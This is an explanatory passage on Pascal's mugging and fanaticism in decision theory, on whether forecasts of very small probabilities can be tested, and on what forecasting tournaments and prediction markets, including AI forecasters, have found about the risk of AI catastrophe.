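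Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. A person ranks the outcomes from worst to best, rather than judging each one separately, and sets aside only the extremes at each end, using them just to break ties. An outcome counts as extreme at the bad end if the total probability of that outcome or anything worse is below the threshold. The thousand AI risks now count together as 0.1%, well above the threshold of one in 100,000.

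But this has odd results when risks build up. Suppose a thousand laboratories apply for licences, and each would add a one-in-a-million risk of extinction. If there is no other risk of extinction, a regulator with a threshold of one in 100,000 can approve the first ten as though they posed no risk, but must count the eleventh's risk almost in full. Pietro Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise method of this kind either leads to fanatical choices after all or produces circular preferences, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

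### Setting a limit on value

Many economists avoid fanaticism by maximizing the expectation of a utility that can never exceed some limit. For losses, one could count n deaths as

loss(n) = 10 billion × n / (n + 10 billion)

Suppose a measure of loss counts 1,000 deaths as almost exactly 1,000 and 8 billion deaths as about 4.4 billion, and never reaches 10 billion however many people die. A mugger's threat with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion then can't have an expected loss greater than a millionth of a death, however many deaths the mugger threatens. A 1% chance of human extinction still has an expected loss of 44 million deaths.

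The difficulty is that, under this formula, very large losses are all almost equally bad. Reducing a disaster from 2 trillion deaths to 1 trillion would be worth about as much as preventing 50 million deaths today. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a limit on how bad outcomes can be, since another year of suffering doesn't seem any less bad just because many others have already occurred.

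If the limit applies to the total value of the universe, the importance of helping people today also depends on what has happened elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that many wonderful things happened in distant galaxies long ago, bringing the total close to its upper limit. Greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions of people in extreme poverty would then have trivial value. Wilkinson adapts a similar objection from the philosopher Derek Parfit: it is hard to believe that a charity should study how well the ancient Egyptians lived before it decides whom to help.

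The limit can even reverse a choice when every outcome is multiplied by the same number. The formula gives a loss of about 1,000 for 1,000 certain deaths and about 2,000 for a 1% chance of 200,000 deaths, so the certain deaths are the better choice. If both numbers of deaths are a million times larger, the losses become about 909 million and 95 million, so the gamble is better. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must either accept reversals like this or let tiny differences in probability have an absurdly large effect on their choices.

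### Karnofsky's adjustment for unreliable estimates

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that many calculations of this kind go wrong earlier, when people take a rough estimate of value literally. In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), he compares a restaurant that averages 5 stars over three reviews with one that averages 4.75 over 200. Most people would sensibly choose the second. They start with an idea of how good restaurants usually are, called a prior, and three reviews aren't enough to move them far from it.

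Karnofsky had Dario Amodei, long before he led Anthropic, write up the mathematics. Suppose that the values of a person's possible actions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s, and that someone estimates the value of one action as x, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation e. By Bayes' rule, the expected value of the action is

(m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

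This is a weighted average of the prior mean and the estimate, with less weight on the less reliable figure. If the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, it simplifies to x / (1 + e²), so an estimate of 1,000 with an error of 1,000 shrinks to 1,000/1,000,001, or about 0.001.

An estimate of 10 with an error of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, which makes it worth a hundred times more than the claim of 1,000. Karnofsky thinks this is right, because a threat to harm one person is more believable than a threat to harm a hundred. He contrasts this approach with assuming that an estimate is 99.99% likely to be worthless and multiplying it by the remaining 0.01%. This seemingly cautious discount would value the claim of 1,000 at 0.1, and a mugger could still get any result he wanted by naming a larger number.

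The result depends on the very thin tails of the bell curve, or normal distribution. Under Karnofsky's prior, the chance that an action is really worth 1,000 or more is a decimal point followed by over 200,000 zeros and then a 1. Anyone who adopts this prior has practically ruled out enormous stakes before considering the mugger's claim. Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written about existential risk, commented under the article that he agreed with adjusting estimates, but that neither a normal nor a log-normal prior is correct for cases like Pascal's mugging.

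Suppose instead that 999 actions in 1,000 come from Karnofsky's narrow distribution, and the other comes from a distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1,000. The same estimate of 1,000, with the same error, is now adjusted down to only about 0.45, which is roughly 450 times the earlier result. With still heavier tails, bigger claims are worth more even after the adjustment. If the chance that an action's value exceeds x falls in proportion to 1/√x, a claim 100 times as large, with an error 100 times as large, is worth about ten times as much after the adjustment.

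For AI, the question is therefore how often a human decision affects the whole future. A few decisions about nuclear weapons may have come close, which would support a prior with a heavier tail than a bell curve, but nobody has a list of past decisions and their values from which to measure that tail. Karnofsky admits that he can't usefully state the right prior even for charities, and he prefers to rely on what he calls intuition.

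His adjustment also does not change the definition of fanaticism, because it changes only what a person believes about an action's value. If she still thinks, after every correction, that there is a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a quadrillion lives, she has to decide what that chance is worth. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected utility. The advice protects him from some muggings but not all.

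### Why every theory has an unwelcome consequence

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, and she accepts. He keeps offering trades that multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each looks like an excellent bargain, so she accepts them all. She dies that night after 50,000 trades, holding a ticket that had a less than 1 in 10²¹ chance of giving her 10^50,000 years.

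Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of how to choose between prizes of different sizes and probabilities must have at least one of three faults. A reckless theory requires people to give up any certain good for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid theory sometimes allows people to refuse an arbitrarily large increase in the prize because its probability would fall slightly. The third kind of theory denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

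Timidity seems less reasonable when applied to particular trades. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to change it so that a win saves 10,000, except that 1% of wins will go wrong and save only 999, which is plainly an improvement. She then offers to multiply the larger number by ten again and reduce the smaller one to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. A timid person must sometimes refuse to swap a raffle like the first for one like the last, although every change along the way looked like an improvement.

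Recklessness has problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that it conflicts with some very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. A reckless person also prefers any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite good, as in Pascal's original wager. Someone who has only a little confidence in a reckless theory may still have to act on it if she handles moral uncertainty by maximizing expected value across theories.

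Wilkinson thinks fanaticism is the least bad option. He asks whether someone with $2,000 should use it to prevent one death from malaria or give it to research that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. His own intuition favours preventing the death, but he distrusts it, because people judge small probabilities badly. For example, mock jurors were as willing to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance.

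That is a good reason to distrust a feeling that tiny chances don't matter. But the argument from the devil's trades also relies on a feeling, that a 0.1% loss in probability is always worth accepting for a big enough prize. Wilkinson admits that people may reject this step without much discomfort, so he relies more on the reversals of scale and the Egyptians. These are serious problems for a simple limit on value, though many people will find them easier to accept than letting someone die for a 1-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of anything.

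### Whether AI catastrophe is such a case

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is far above the mugger's 1 in 10 quadrillion, and so is 1%. A government that reduced the risk of extinction from 10% to 9% would save 80 million people in expectation, counting only those alive today. It could cap the value it assigns to any outcome, or ignore all risks below one in 100,000, and still have a strong reason to act. The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* (2015) criticizes a trend of calling any argument with a low probability and huge stakes a Pascal's mugging. The Pascal's mugging objection does apply to someone who thinks the risk is one in a trillion and still wants to halt AI development for the sake of future generations.

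The case for discounting may also apply to individual contributions. Even if the risk of catastrophe is 10%, one researcher's career or one donor's grant is very unlikely to decide whether it happens. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* notes that some people reply that working on such causes is more like voting. Suppose a vote has a 1-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better government would be worth £100 to each of 60 million people. The expected benefit of the vote is £600, and few would call the voter a fanatic. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes a working paper in which Petra Kosonen argues that the case for protecting the far future survives even if people ignore very small probabilities.

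Defenders also mention seat belts, which people wear although the chance of needing one on a single journey is tiny. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* accepts that wearing one isn't fanatical but denies that the example justifies any sacrifice for a one-in-a-million chance of a huge reward. Wearing a seat belt takes almost no effort, and over a lifetime of journeys the small risks add up to a substantial one.

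Small contributions to AI safety can also add up, but only if the work as a whole can succeed. Voters know that someone will win and that votes decide who. But a thousand grants might all depend on the same mistaken idea about how to control AI, in which case none of them would help. It therefore makes sense to start with the chance that the combined effort will succeed. A donor who provides a ten-thousandth of that effort is like a voter if the chance is 10%, but much closer to Pascal if it is one in a trillion.

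Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2020) shows how easily reasoning from tiny probabilities can spread to everyday choices. A mugger in a pub tries to persuade Pascal to buy him a pint. Without claiming magical powers, he makes the plausible argument that everyday actions have some minute chance of affecting humanity's long-term future. Pascal could answer that refusing might also affect it, perhaps for the better. This answer is weaker against AI safety work, because people at least design that work to make catastrophe less likely, although DiGiovanni would doubt that they can know its overall effect.

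These arguments become much more powerful when they include future people. In 2013 Bostrom imagined a population of a billion living on Earth for another billion years. If each person lives a hundred years, there would be 10¹⁶ future lives, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would save 100 million lives in expectation. David Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that the usual calculations greatly exaggerate what is at stake.

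Thorstad objects that this is a reduction in the total risk over ten million centuries, whereas people today can mostly affect the risk in their own century. If the risk is r in each century, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting the billion years, r must be below about two in a million. Ord puts the risk for the present century at about one in six, nearly 100,000 times higher.

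If the risk were 20% in every century, humanity could expect to last only about five more centuries. Lowering this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would then add about 50 lives in expectation in Bostrom's scenario, instead of 100 million. So, perhaps surprisingly, people who think existential risk is high and will stay high should put a lower value on reducing it now.

Thorstad applies the same corrections to a proposed $250 billion programme to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Its proponents had estimated that, under their most favourable model, it would cost between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life saved. The cost rises to between $250 and $1,000 if we assume a total risk of 20% per century and count only the reduction in this century. The best global health charities can save a year of life for about $100. Thorstad's third objection is that such calculations assume a large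 and steady population, although standard demographic models give a significant chance that the population will fall far below a billion.

Ord and others reply that humanity is in an unusually dangerous period and that the risk will soon fall and stay low. Some people expect well-controlled AI to bring this about. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, the same reduction of 10⁻⁸ would save about 10 million lives in Bostrom's scenario. Thorstad largely sets aside the prediction that risk will fall in this paper, so his corrections have much less force for anyone who accepts it. They still show how much of the astronomical value depends on a prediction about the next million years.

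At about $5,000 a life, a donor with $1 million can save around 200 people by paying for bed nets against malaria. An AI safety grant of the same size would save more lives in expectation if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 40 million, counting only the 8 billion people now alive. With Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, a reduction of more than 1 in 50 trillion would be enough. The donor would have to judge whether her grant's true effect is nearer to 1 in 4 million or 1 in 400 million, and no one has a record of judging such chances correctly.

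## Whether calibration can be tested at the extremes

A track record would have to contain millions of cases to show that someone judges chances of 1 in 4 million correctly. Statisticians estimate the number needed using the rule of three, which they often use when nobody in a drug trial has had a particular side effect.

Suppose the drug harms each patient with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n patients all escape harm is (1 − p)^n. For small p this is about e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n patients without harm, the 95% upper limit on the probability is

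p ≈ 3/n

Any higher probability would have made the clean run less than 5% likely.

If a forecaster gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, her figure was probably too high. If she gives each event 1 in 10,000, about 30,000 must fail to happen before the same conclusion is justified. Near-certain forecasts are no easier to test, because giving an event 99% means giving 1% to its not happening. It takes 300 successes in a row to suggest that 99% was too low, and 30,000 to suggest the same about a figure like Yampolskiy's 99.99%.

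A short record can show that a forecaster's figures are far too low. If she gives each of 300 events a 1 in 10,000 chance and the right figure is 1%, there is a 95% chance that at least one will happen, while her figures imply only a 3% chance. But a short record can't confirm a tiny probability, because we would expect none of the 300 events to happen whether the right figure was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a billion. To measure a frequency to within about 50% either way, we need around 16 occurrences, which means 1,600 forecasts at 1% or 160,000 at 1 in 10,000.

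All these numbers apply only if the cases are independent. If a single crisis could bring down a hundred banks, asking whether each will fail this year is more like asking one question than a hundred.

### A perfect forecaster and a cautious one

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a much more pessimistic conclusion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event, but G never gives a figure below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that each forecaster would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier rule, for F to have a 95% chance of scoring better.

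The numbers are so large because F and G would treat 99% of events identically, and F's advantage on the rest is small. If ε is the lowest probability G gives, F's average advantage over all events is of order ε² for the logarithmic score and ε³ for the Brier score. Each forecaster's scores also vary by luck, with a variance of about 0.1. To average this variation down below F's advantage takes of order 1/ε⁴ forecasts for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score. If ε is 0.01, that is a hundred million and a trillion forecasts respectively.

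But Narayanan and Kapoor have F and G answer different questions, so most of the luck comes from events on which the two would have agreed. In a tournament where both answer the same questions, that luck affects them equally and cancels out. This reference's own calculation, below, shows how much difference this makes.

The two differ only when the true probability p is below ε. If such an event happens, G's logarithmic penalty is smaller than F's by ln(ε/p). If it doesn't, G's penalty is larger by about ε − p. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is

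∫₀^ε [(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)] dp = ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4

and its variance is close to

∫₀^ε p [ln(ε/p)]² dp = ε²/4

After N questions, F's lead averages Nε²/4, with a standard deviation of (ε/2)√N. On a bell curve, F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the average lead is 1.645 standard deviations, so

N = (2 × 1.645/ε)² ≈ 11/ε²

With ε at 1%, that is about 110,000 questions rather than a hundred million. Only about 1,100 of them have true probabilities below 1%, and the rest contribute nothing to the difference in scores. For the Brier score, the average advantage is ε³/3 and the variance is about ε⁴/3, so N is about 8/ε², or 80,000 questions. The Brier score penalizes G very lightly, but luck also has less effect on the difference in scores.

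The bell curve is only a rough approximation here, because five or six of those 1,100 unlikely events would happen, and one more or less changes the observed rate a good deal. Allowing for this raises the totals to roughly 140,000 and 100,000.

The table compares this test with the rule of three. The table's last column uses the bell curve and the logarithmic score, and counts only questions whose true probabilities are below G's lowest figure.

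| Probability | Non-events in a row that count against it | Questions needed to detect a forecaster who never goes lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 1,100 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 110,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 11 million |

A large tournament could detect a forecaster who systematically exaggerates risks near 1%, since it could ask 1,100 questions about unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that nobody could detect systematic exaggeration of small risks is therefore too strong, though it is close to the truth for risks of one in a million.

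Their argument about AI doesn't depend on the arithmetic, though. Whether AI will cause extinction is a single question, so even if a forecaster had done well on 110,000 rare events, we would still have to decide whether that skill carries over to this one.

### Near-certain forecasts in tournaments and markets

People's extreme forecasts have been much less reliable than their moderate ones. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) examined 494,552 forecasts by 2,860 volunteers in the first three years of the Good Judgment Project. Overall the volunteers were very well calibrated. On average they were 65.4% confident in the outcome they thought most likely, and were right 63.3% of the time. But outcomes they gave a 95% chance happened 90% of the time, and outcomes they called certain happened only 84% of the time.

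About 7.8% of the forecasts that Moore and colleagues studied, or nearly 39,000, expressed complete certainty. Many were bold forecasts made soon after a question opened. An hour of training combined with teamwork cut average overconfidence from 4.3 percentage points to 0.7, but accuracy still dropped at confidence levels near 100% in every group. The study excluded superforecasters, who may have done better.

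The effective sample is also smaller than the number of forecasts, because they all concerned just 344 questions. If a thousand people are certain that the same candidate will win an election, they will all be right or all be wrong. Even if all 344 questions had been about unlikely events, the rule of three would have allowed a test of forecasts near 1%, but not much lower. The tournament's sponsor aimed for events with a probability between 10% and 90%, because it considered questions outside that range too easy.

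Prediction markets cover far more events. Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 3 cents suggests a probability of about 3%. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) studied 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts and found that political prices were too close to 50%. Political contracts that traded at 70 cents a week before the outcome paid off about 83% of the time.

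Le excluded prices below 5 cents and above 95, where a small change in price makes a very large difference to the odds. For political contracts more than a month from resolution, he found that multiplying the log odds by 1.73 made prices match outcomes best. If the same correction held at 1 cent, the right probability would be about 1 in 2,800, but he didn't test that. A trader on Kalshi couldn't express such a probability either, since the lowest price there is 1 cent.

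In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) examined the ends of the probability scale using about 590,000 resolved Polymarket contracts. They looked for a bias familiar from horse racing, in which bettors pay too much for outsiders and too little for favourites. Contracts priced at 90 cents or more paid off more often than their prices implied, by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points.

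The result for contracts priced below 10 cents depends on how they are weighted. Buyers lost about 19 cents per dollar spent, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain. They lost 6 cents if each contract has equal weight, and gained 4 cents if each event does. An event such as an election can have dozens of contracts, one for each candidate, and buyers of unlikely outcomes generally did worse in events with many contracts. The result was clearer for politics than for the market as a whole. Buyers of unlikely political outcomes lost 46 cents per dollar, so they paid nearly twice what the contracts were worth.

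Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers' losses on unlikely outcomes were no smaller in events where Polymarket let traders tie up less money. This is evidence against explaining the high prices of such outcomes by the cost of betting against them, where a trader might have to tie up 97 cents to earn 3. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (2026) mentions an earlier study of some 300,000 contracts that found the same overpricing on Kalshi.

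So the market as a whole was accurate to within about one percentage point at both ends of the scale. That is impressive for a price of 8 cents, but too coarse to help decide between probabilities of 1% and 0.01%.

### Forecasts over decades

Most of these questions closed within months, and the evidence on longer forecasts is thinner and less encouraging. Moore and colleagues report that the political experts in Philip Tetlock's study, published in 2005, were overconfident by 12 percentage points on average. The gap was more than 20 points for long-term forecasts in their own fields and about 3 points for short-term forecasts outside them.

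The experts in that study had no training in probability, little feedback and no reward for accuracy, so they may have done worse than careful forecasters would. Le found the opposite error in prices more than a month before a contract closed, which were too close to 50%. Prices in the last hour had almost no average distortion.

In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues reported on forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Some expertise can therefore remain useful over decades. But the researchers chose slow-moving subjects, partly to give forecasters a fair chance, and advanced AI changes faster.

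Reciprocal scoring rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, so they can be scored before the outcome is known. In tests on the effects of Covid-19 policies, it produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would carry over to AI catastrophe. The method assumes that people who work harder get closer to the truth, and that they have no better way than this to predict what others will say. When there is little evidence, people may instead repeat the last published median. They will also all score well if they share the same mistake.

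### Whether AI forecasters could supply the missing data

AI systems are good candidates for a test that needs 30,000 forecasts because they can answer thousands of questions. But they have to forecast well first, and people disagree about whether any system yet matches the best humans.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares superforecasters with language models on ForecastBench, a test that continually adds new questions. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that superforecasters were still ahead of every language model they had tested. A month later, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) claimed in *AIA Forecaster* that a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater matched superforecasters. In that system, several AI agents each search the news and make a forecast, and another agent checks facts on which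 they disagree. The main comparison used questions whose answers were already known, so the searches could have returned news from after the intended forecast date.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had likely matched superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a score that did not differ significantly from the superforecasters', but this does not show that the two are equal. The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and it planned a new round for autumn 2026.

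Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, replied that it was unfair to compare new machines with two-year-old human forecasts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus's summary of its analyses up to May 2026, reports that its best human forecasters had beaten the bots in every comparison. But the four head-to-head tournaments it describes ended in mid-2025, and the bots have improved since then. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey from August, cites one result showing parity and another showing experts ahead.

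*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises a more basic problem, which is that if a system stays close to the market price, its record mostly reflects the market's accuracy. ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction markets and similar platforms, and usually shows forecasters a market price from ten days before their answers are due. Dominus analysed 423,396 forecasts on these questions and found that 442 of 527 entries scored significantly worse than the market price on the due date. None scored reliably better after he corrected for running 527 tests. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest, but the superforecasters' result rests on only 57 resolved questions.

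There are too few market questions to test a probability of 1 in 10,000, although about half have prices within 5 cents of 0 or 1. The largest set that any AI system had answered contained 3,076 questions, of which perhaps 1,500 were in that range. Even if all 1,500 turned out as expected, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.2% on the chance of a surprise, which is twenty times 1 in 10,000. Smaller contests are no use because the limit is even higher. The Metaculus Cup, which Scott Alexander discusses in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), has about fifty questions a season, so its limit would be 6%.

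AI systems' extreme forecasts are also hard to interpret. According to Alur and colleagues, language models hedge, and may say 60% when 85% would be right, or 95% when the outcome is certain, because something unexpected could happen. The Bridgewater system therefore applies a statistical correction that moves its final probabilities away from 50%. But *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) cites three studies in which models' stated probabilities were often overconfident. Hedging and overconfidence could each occur with different models and questions, which is a reason not to apply one correction everywhere. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) found that all the models it selected were better calibrated than the market across 1,367 events, but 76% of those events were sports.

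Successful bot builders often avoid extreme forecasts. Metaculus surveyed entrants in its autumn 2025 tournament and found that 38% of the winners had set limits on how high or low their bots could go. Winners who set limits tended to score better than those who didn't, probably because a bot that misreads one question and answers with near certainty can lose a season's gains. Limits are a good tactic, but if a bot can't go below 2%, we can't test whether it would be well calibrated at 0.01%.

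AI systems can thus provide plenty of forecasts, but people have observed the outcomes of too few rare events to test them against. ForecastBench already generates half its questions automatically from records such as share prices and economic statistics. A larger version could include tens of thousands of questions about whether some quantity will make a very unusual move. This would probably show which systems can tell a 1% chance from a 0.1% chance on such questions, but it would provide little evidence about their forecasts of events that appear in no record.

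### Yes-or-no accuracy and the size of losses

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader who writes about rare events, thinks that even a perfect record on yes-or-no questions would miss what matters most. A forecaster can correctly predict that a loss will exceed some level without knowing by how much.

Suppose a war has a 1% chance of killing more than a million people. If it does, let the chance that deaths exceed x million be x^(−α), where a smaller α makes enormous wars more common. The average number of deaths in such a war is then α/(α − 1) million. If α is 3, the average is 1.5 million, and the 1% chance gives 15,000 expected deaths. If α is 1.1, the average is 11 million, and the expected deaths are 110,000. A forecaster who says 1% gets the same Brier score in both cases. If α is 1 or less, the average is infinite unless deaths are capped at the world's population. Distributions in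 which a few huge cases account for much of the total are called fat-tailed.

In 2022 Taleb and colleagues called research on superforecasting a "masquerade" for assessing extreme losses with tournaments instead of extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates the chance of record-breaking events from the largest ones observed. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the tournaments were meant to help intelligence analysts with questions that would soon have answers, and had never been meant to assess extreme losses. They also pointed out that Taleb had praised Tetlock's earlier work, which used the same Brier scores to show that experts were poorly calibrated.

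Tetlock and colleagues argue that the two approaches serve different purposes. A forecaster tries to separate real threats from false alarms, while a government decides how many false alarms it will tolerate. In their rough model, superforecasters who catch half of all real threats also raise the alarm in 16% of harmless cases, compared with 31% for ordinary forecasters. Catching 99% of real threats increases those rates to 90% and 96%. In this model, forecasting skill makes little difference to someone as cautious as Taleb, because almost everything sets off the alarm.

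They concede that their methods will probably help less as events become rarer, though they say nobody knows at what point the methods stop helping. In return, they want Taleb to admit that extreme caution also depends on judgements of probability. Someone can tell a frightening story about almost any technology, including genetically modified crops and particle colliders. If a government may not ask how likely such a story is, anyone who tells one persuasively enough can block the technology.

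Taleb and colleagues would limit precaution to systemic risks with fat tails, which excludes many such stories. But a government would still need to decide which of the remaining stories to act on, which is hard without considering how likely they are. Taleb's criticism is more persuasive against people who cite a superforecaster's record on elections to support a figure like 0.1% for AI catastrophe, since the tournaments never tested such estimates.

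*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026), a paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, supports Taleb's distinction between yes-or-no accuracy and accuracy about size. Merrill and colleagues had language models forecast quantities in simulated games. More capable models generally did better on long-range yes-or-no questions, such as whether a treasury would grow, but worse when they had to give a range of values for the same kinds of quantity. Merrill and colleagues also found a similar split in US measles records, where more capable models were about as accurate on yes-or-no questions but gave worse forecasts of the range.

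More capable models did worse on quantities that grew faster and faster and then collapsed, because they detected the growth and projected it further. Asked about Brazil's hyperinflation in the 1980s, one model wrote that a currency reform might stop it, but still followed the trend and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high. In simulations where growth was steady before a similar fall, more capable models did better, as usual.

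These models mostly erred by predicting extremes that didn't happen, whereas Taleb worries about forecasters who fail to predict real ones. The experiments also tested forecasts only up to the level that each model gave a 10% chance of being exceeded. They show that a good yes-or-no score can hide bad judgement about size, but they don't show how well anyone forecasts events with a 1 in 10,000 chance.

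This distinction matters less for human extinction, because extinction either happens or doesn't, and the number of people alive limits the immediate deaths. It matters more for broader definitions of doom, such as Amodei's "really, really badly", which could cover anything from thousands of deaths to billions, so two people could both say 25% and expect losses that differ by a factor of a million.

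## What forecasting tournaments on AI risk have found

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to rule out this kind of ambiguity when it ran the XPT, its tournament on existential risks, from June to October 2022. In the XPT, "catastrophe" meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. The institute wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade one another, and whether people who are good at forecasting a year or two ahead hold any particular view about the rest of the century.

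### Four rounds of forecasts

The tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with top records on short-run questions, and 80 experts on AI, other threats or existential risk in general. (Another of its posts gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts.) The experts were unrepresentative of their fields, since 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

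Participants first answered the questions alone, then discussed them online in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a third round in which the organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the merged teams debated again and made new forecasts. In the last round, participants read another team's arguments before giving their final forecasts.

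The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would change other people's views in the right direction. Participants could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations, but only if they also predicted one another's forecasts well. The organisers needed this second test because nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100.

### Scoring forecasts that nobody can check

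The test is a form of reciprocal scoring, which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) explain in detail in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. Organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into two teams and ask each team to predict the other's median forecast. Suppose the question is how likely AI is to cause extinction before 2100, and Team B's median is 2%. A member of Team A who predicted 3% scores better than a colleague who predicted 10%, and both learn their scores within days.

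Ideally, this rewards the same work as ordinary scoring. A member of Team A can't talk to Team B, but she knows that its members are careful and have much the same evidence. If she expects them to get close to the truth, her best prediction of their median is her own best estimate of the truth. When everyone reasons this way, nobody can improve their expected score by changing only their own answer, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

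Repeating the last published median can also be an equilibrium, because a forecaster who expects the others to do it scores best by doing the same. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore want rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical or unattractive. They call reciprocal scoring a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias, or helps to predict outcomes that people can check.

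Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the XPT participants who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Better judges may be less worried, but people also tend to assume that others think as they do. If most participants put extinction by AI below 1%, someone who believes 0.5% will predict their answers well without any special skill. Someone who believes 20% will probably guess too high, whether or not she is right about AI.

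### What the two groups predicted

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The AI figure for experts comes from those who specialised in AI.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts' median probability for extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. Individuals differed far more, as the hundredfold gap that Narayanan and Kapoor cite shows. Even among superforecasters, first-round probabilities for extinction by AI before the end of 2030 ranged from 0 to 21.9%, with a median of one in a million.

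The medians have fairly narrow confidence intervals. For extinction from any cause, the top of the 95% interval was two to five times the bottom, depending on the group. These intervals measure how precisely the sample estimates each group's median. They don't measure how unsure each forecaster was, or how far the whole group might be from the truth.

Part of the gap between the groups comes from different views on how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is roughly AI that can do any work people can, and the experts thought its early arrival more likely than the superforecasters did. When the superforecasters assumed that AGI, or AI with similarly large effects, would arrive by 2070, their median probability of extinction by AI more than quadrupled, to above 1.5%. But people who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pandemics and nuclear war.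 Beliefs about AI alone can't easily explain that pattern, and these people may think the world is more fragile than others do.

Some forecasters with excellent records disagree with the XPT's superforecasters. Thirteen members of Samotsvety, the team whose record Scott Alexander cites, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, assuming no other catastrophe came before such systems existed. The XPT's superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe. The events differ, because a takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity, but the difference in wording is unlikely to explain a twelvefold gap.

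### Why so few people changed their minds

After four months of discussion, neither group had changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence by Bayes' rule, but less so if people look for evidence that supports what they already think, and do so more freely when no result that could embarrass them is due in their lifetimes. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-run but not short-run forecasts, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long run.

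That pattern also fits an honest belief that AI will be safe until it becomes far more capable than people, and then very dangerous. Someone who believes this should make ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

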